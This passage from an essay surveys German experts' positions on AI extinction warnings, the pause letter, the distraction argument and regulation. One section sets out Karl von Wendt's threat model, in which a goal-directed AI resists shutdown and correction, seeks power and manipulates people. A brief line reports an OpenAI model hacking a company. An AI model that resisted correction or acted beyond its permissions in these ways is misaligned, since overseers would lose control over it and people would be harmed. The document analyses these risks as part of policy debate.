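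That is a fair reading, but ratings are an imperfect measure of attention. A participant can rate both dangers nine out of ten, whereas the distraction argument is about what happens when people have to choose between them. Hoes and Gilardi collected some measures closer to a choice, including a ranking of risks and support for a petition, but their short article focuses on the three ratings. The experiments also began eight months after the extinction statement. Many people in the control group had probably already seen such warnings, and five more headlines might add little to a year of news coverage.

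### Lawmakers and money

A critic can accept all of these results and reply that the public was never the main concern. A survey respondent can easily worry about two things at once, but a parliamentary committee has a fixed number of hours, a summit has one agenda, and a foundation that pays for research on runaway AI cannot spend the same money on research into biased insurers. Such institutions could be considerably distracted without a survey of the public showing it.

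In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the distraction argument from four effects that critics ascribe to talk of existential risk: more hype and investment, technology executives who dominate the policy debate, companies that steer discussion towards the future, and politicians who legislate for future systems. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether the talk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter and so has an interest in the answer. Their reasoning therefore needs close checking, though this interest is not grounds for dismissing it.

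Their answer on investment is convincing. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold after 2022, to 25.2 billion dollars, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than warnings of extinction. On executives, they note that politicians have always listened to powerful industries, and that these industries have usually played down risks, as tobacco companies did.

The evidence on legislation is weaker. Swoboda and colleagues point out that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other present concerns in 2024 but vetoed one on catastrophic risk, and that President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. These examples show that politicians did not forget present harms, although the vetoed bill did take up legislators' time. According to the distraction argument, lawmakers would have done more about those harms if nobody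 had warned of extinction, and the evidence doesn't rule that out.

Swoboda and colleagues also accept that the AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, emphasised existential risk. They consider this normal for an international meeting, just as climate summits put global warming ahead of habitat loss. The comparison is reasonable, but it implies, as the critics argue, that one subject can crowd out another on a summit's agenda. They concede that some distraction is possible. For example, developers who worry about present harms might prioritise removing biased and toxic material from training data, which may do nothing to prevent extinction. They nevertheless judge the distraction argument "largely unsupported", partly because regulation of present harms may also reduce existential risk. The pause letter gives this some support, since its proposals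 included watermarks and liability for harm caused by AI, both of which would help against harms from the systems of 2023.

DFKI's own projects are a small German example. News-polygraph started in the same month as the extinction statement, so the research ministry had presumably approved the money before either warning could influence the decision. Three years later the ministry was funding a successor project on the same subject. The warnings evidently did not end this line of funding, but one renewal is not enough to tell whether the ministry would have spent more without them. That would require comparing how budgets and legislation on present harms developed after 2023 in places where the warnings dominated the debate and places where they hardly featured.

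## German supporters and critics of the warnings

German supporters of the warnings differed in how much they emphasised extinction. Holger Hoos, a professor of AI at RWTH Aachen University, signed the pause letter but hardly spoke about extinction when he explained why. Karl von Wendt fears extinction and supports calls for a moratorium. He completed a doctorate on AI in 1988, founded several AI companies and writes novels about the risks of AI under the name Karl Olsberg. Urs Gasser, a governance scholar in Munich, and Georg Rehm, Burchardt's colleague at DFKI, criticised the pause letter within two weeks of its date. Neither was responding to the extinction statement, which appeared about two months later.

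### Which risk matters most

Von Wendt explained his fear to Reinhard Heil in *Artificial intelligence out of control?* (2024), an interview in a German journal of technology assessment. He began with the difficulty of getting a contractor to build a house exactly as one wants. Clients may explain their wishes badly, the contractor may want to do as little as possible for the money, and some defects only show years later. Von Wendt thinks all three problems are worse with an AI, because people understand it less well than they understand each other and cannot take it to court.

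An AI that pursues a goal and plans using a detailed model of the world, including itself, would not reach that goal if someone switched it off or gave it a different one. Preventing both is therefore useful for almost any goal, and so is gaining power. These "instrumental goals" conflict with people's wish to correct the system. If it can manipulate people or machines well enough to win that conflict, the outcome depends on whether its original goal covered everything people care about. Von Wendt cites Stuart Russell's remark that an AI may push to an extreme any variable its designers forgot. For example, more computing power helps with nearly every goal, and an AI that built server farms without limit could heat the planet. Designers could rule that out, but they may not know every variable that matters, just as nobody knew to worry about carbon dioxide when industrialisation began. The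 system would not have to resemble a human. It might be unable to fry an egg and still get people to serve its goal, as a dictator does.

The most doubtful step is from having a goal to resisting correction, which von Wendt considers almost inevitable. It is plausible for a system that tries to maximise one thing indefinitely. A system with a limited task, or one trained to accept correction, has less reason to resist, though von Wendt could reply that nobody knows how to check whether such training has worked. In 2024 he conceded that GPT-4 and Gemini were not yet agents in his sense, since they did not make long-term plans and pursue them systematically. That concession is less reassuring after the Claude incidents of 2026, in which models worked for many hours without human intervention, although working independently for a long time is different from resisting being switched off.

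Heil also raised the commentator Sascha Lobo's suspicion that AI companies like to talk about speculative future risks because it distracts from current ones. Von Wendt said he understood why people distrusted Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who might be speaking out of commercial calculation or self-importance while doing everything to bring about the danger. But more than 200 well-known scientists had signed the extinction statement too, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman had signed a similar appeal later that year. Von Wendt thought it arrogant of Lobo to call such people "useful idiots", and wanted to discuss their arguments instead of their motives.

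This is a good reply to the claim that the warnings are only a business strategy, since university researchers like Russell had no chatbot to sell. It is a weaker reason to ignore motives altogether. The extinction statement contains no argument, so its force comes from the people who signed it, and it is fair to ask what they stood to gain. Von Wendt sells novels about runaway AI, but he gives an argument whose steps readers can check regardless of his motives. Suspicion about motives has persisted. When an OpenAI model hacked a company in July 2026, Svenja Bergt commented in the Berlin newspaper taz that the excitement suited the big technology companies because it made them look powerful.

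Von Wendt complained that Germany hardly took existential risk from AI seriously, although it was already high on the political agenda in the United States and Britain. Heil objected that the German Ethics Council and others had studied the risks of AI intensively, but agreed that loss of control received less attention. By the autumn of 2026, the media, at least, were paying more attention to it. Stoppel (2026), in *KI außer Kontrolle*, covered dangers from deepfakes to superintelligence for the news channel n-tv, and freenet's *Welche konkreten Gefahren drohen durch KI?* (2026) presented both the fear of extinction and the criticism that this fear is a distraction. In November, the Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Wenn die Geschichte der Menschheit ein Tag ist* called a documentary by the public broadcaster ARD on the possible end of civilisation perhaps the most important of the year.

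Hoos had more modest worries in 2023. In *Europe must invest in AI*, a Humboldt Foundation interview about his signature, he talked about weaknesses in current systems, security holes in AI-written software, and the dominance of the American companies Microsoft and Google, but he did not mention extinction.

Two years later he asked whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) was desirable at all. He defined it as AI that covers the whole range of human intelligence, including emotional intelligence. At Science Media Center Germany's August 2025 press briefing, *Sind Sprachmodelle ein Weg zu genereller künstlicher Intelligenz?*, he said it would be a catastrophe, to put it mildly, if AGI became available the day after tomorrow, because society and the economy were completely unprepared. He was thinking of the effects on jobs, production and economic power, which need not amount to an existential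 risk.

Hoos also thought AGI was very far off. He saw no way for language models to learn rigorous logical reasoning through scaling or gradual improvement. Thilo Hagendorff, who studies the ethics of generative AI in Stuttgart and sat on the same panel, warned against relying on the current limits of models. The proofs of November 2026 support Hagendorff, at least for mathematics, but have nothing to do with emotional intelligence. Lean, the program that checked them, is also a rule-based system of the kind Hoos considered indispensable. If AGI is closer than Hoos believed, his point about an unprepared society becomes more urgent.

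In *Holger Hoos*, a ZDFheute television item from September 2026, Hoos expected misuse of AI to increase and wanted AI companies to be held more strictly responsible. RWTH Aachen lists another appearance by him five days later, on "the potential danger of AI for humanity". The title shows that he now discusses the subject publicly, but not how large he thinks the danger is.

In his interview with TUM, Gasser said that the signatories were distracting from a nuanced discussion of technologies entering the market by raising the "specter" of AGI. ChatGPT was already reproducing misinformation and bias on a large scale, and it was unclear what would happen to the data its users entered. Yet he agreed with the signatories that probably nobody knew how to train extremely powerful systems to be always reliable, helpful, honest and harmless. Von Wendt's argument starts from much the same gap in knowledge,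 but he and Gasser disagree about how urgent it is.

Rehm said much less. On 29 March 2023, a member of several World Wide Web Consortium mailing lists forwarded a news report about the letter, arguing that a warning from hundreds of experts was reason to pause and reflect. Rehm replied the next morning, dismissing the letter as hype and recommending a blog post by the linguist Emily Bender. He wrote in his own name, not on behalf of DFKI or Burchardt. The Stack quoted Bender as saying that the risks had "never been about 'too powerful AI'" but were about concentrated power, oppression, and damage to the information ecosystem and the natural environment. If Rehm agrees with her, he shares at least one of Hoos's reasons for concern.

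The replies to Rehm were mixed. In the thread *Re: Open letter urging to pause AI* (2023), Krzysztof Janowicz objected that posts like Bender's were activism rather than science, though he too worried more about human stupidity than about artificial intelligence. Young (2023) wrote that he would not wait for peer-reviewed confirmation before telling his family to avoid an unexploded mine. The comparison holds only if there is some reason to think the object is a mine, which Rehm disputed. But Rehm gave no argument of his own, and calling a warning hype does not show that it is false.

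### Whether to pause

Hoos wanted to use the six months to find out where current systems were weak and which rules would reduce the risks. He told the interviewer that more time would be better but that holding development back for longer was unrealistic. He thought it important that the letter had started a public debate about whether to let the technology "run wild".

Von Wendt wanted a much longer halt. He thought it wisest to stop developing general AI until people understood it better and knew how to control it, and he welcomed anything that slowed what he called a race across a minefield. In 2024 he feared that the critical phase might begin before the end of the decade.

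Gasser objected that nobody could enforce the pause worldwide and that six months was too short to put the proposed regulations into effect. He was right about the time, since the European Parliament did not hold its final vote on the AI Act until almost a year after his interview, and that law was already well advanced when he spoke. But this is also an argument for a longer pause. His claim about enforcement is harder to judge. The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* concluded that the letter had no effect on the industry's pace, but that only shows that companies ignored a request. No government tried to impose a moratorium, for instance by monitoring the large pools of computing power that the signatories wanted tracked.

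On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute launched another open letter, this time calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, which Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) explained as AI vastly more capable than humans. The signatories want the ban to stay until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 scientists, politicians and celebrities at the launch, and the Future of Life Institute has since recorded 134,015 signatures. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, no previous open letter on AI safety had attracted such a broad group, which included five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and politicians from left and right.

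Because the ban has conditions instead of a deadline, Gasser's complaint about six months no longer applies. The ban would probably be harder to enforce, since governments would have to maintain it indefinitely and decide which systems were on the way to superintelligence. The proposal is close to what von Wendt wanted in 2024, though he would have stopped general AI well before it surpassed humans in everything. No evidence has turned up that he, Hoos, Gasser, Rehm or Burchardt signed, but the list is so long that this does not mean any of them refused.

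### What to do instead

The two supporters of a pause have quite different plans for AI. Hoos wanted the EU to spend about 10 billion euros on a large public research centre, a "CERN for AI" named after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. It would be open to researchers worldwide and would help Europe develop language models that could compete with GPT-4. When people doubted that Europe could catch up, he pointed to Airbus, which most experts had once given no chance against Boeing. FAU's *AI recommendations for the German government* (2023) reported that in October 2023 he and other holders of Germany's Humboldt Professorships for AI adopted proposals to the government, including funding research that takes a broad view of AI.

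Hoos has kept to this idea. RWTH Aachen lists a January 2026 opinion piece titled "the EU's 'CERN for AI' is nothing of the sort". In October 2026 he was one of five researchers who assessed the German government's planned cooperation with the chip maker Nvidia. Glauner, Ommer and colleagues (2026), in *Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität*, considered the plan sensible but no substitute for European hardware and software. The reported investment was in the hundreds of millions of euros, less than a tenth of what Hoos had wanted the EU to spend.

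Von Wendt would presumably see a European competitor to GPT-4 as another entrant in a dangerous race. He wanted the money to go to specialised systems like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins from their chemical formulas. He admitted that someone could use such a system to develop biological weapons, but he saw no danger of it acquiring instrumental goals and escaping control. He also called for research into the conditions under which AI becomes uncontrollable, so that people could draw red lines.

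Gasser also asked for red lines, but around uses that society does not want even if they are technically possible, such as autonomous weapons. For everything else he recommended risk management from development to use, with stricter requirements where more was at stake. Many tools already existed, including 70 pages of American guidance on finding and managing bias in AI, and he thought the essential question was whether anyone would apply them. He favoured independent audits, like vehicle inspections. In September 2026 Daniela Gerd tom Markotten, the new managing director of the Hasso Plattner Institute in Potsdam, made a similar proposal for American technology companies, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Managerin an Techbosse* (2026).

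Hoos, von Wendt and Gasser all want regulation. Gasser approved of the AI Act's general approach. Von Wendt doubted that the Act's rules would achieve much, but he was glad that Germany had failed to get large language models exempted from it. Rehm does not mention regulation in his short email, but *Die Herausforderung der KI liegt jenseits der Singularität*, an article on the website of his employer, DFKI, calls for rules that secure transparency, responsibility and human control.

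On regulation, Gasser and von Wendt disagree mainly about whether an inspector can tell that a system is safe. Gasser acknowledged that AI is harder to audit than cars, since some systems change as people use them and experts cannot foresee every effect on society, but he still thought audits were worthwhile. Von Wendt believed that beyond some level of capability, which nobody can locate, nobody can predict whether a general AI will escape control. If he is right, a system could pass its inspection and still be dangerous, and stopping before that level would be the safer policy. The case for a general halt is much weaker if inspectors can find such dangers in time.

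### Burchardt's position

Burchardt's documented views cover only a small part of this debate.

| | Most important risk | Pause in development | Other measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoos | In 2023, weak systems and the power of a few companies; in 2025, also a society unprepared for AGI | Signed the pause letter | Regulation, a public European AI centre |
| Von Wendt | Loss of control over general AI | Supports a moratorium | Specialised AI, research on red lines, regulation |
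| Gasser (2023) | Harms from products already on the market | Against | Bans on some uses, risk management, audits |
| Rehm (2023) | Unknown, but recommended Bender's criticism | Called the letter hype; view of a pause as such unknown | Unknown |
| Burchardt | Unknown; speaks mostly about present harms | Unknown | Human control of problematic decisions, explanations, balanced data; view of further regulation unknown |

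Burchardt's proposals resemble Gasser's more than von Wendt's, because they are meant for systems that people already use. This does not mean that he shared Gasser's opinion of the letter, since Hoos was also concerned about the flaws of existing systems and signed it. Hoos and Burchardt seem to want similar things from AI. Burchardt wants a person to check what the machine prepares, while Hoos, according to JARA's *Disillusionment in the US*, sees AI's main potential in assisting people rather than replacing them.

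The human control that Burchardt proposes helps only as long as people can still overrule the machine. Von Wendt defines an uncontrollable AI as one that can get around every attempt to overrule it. As far as the record shows, Burchardt has not said publicly whether he thinks such a system is possible.
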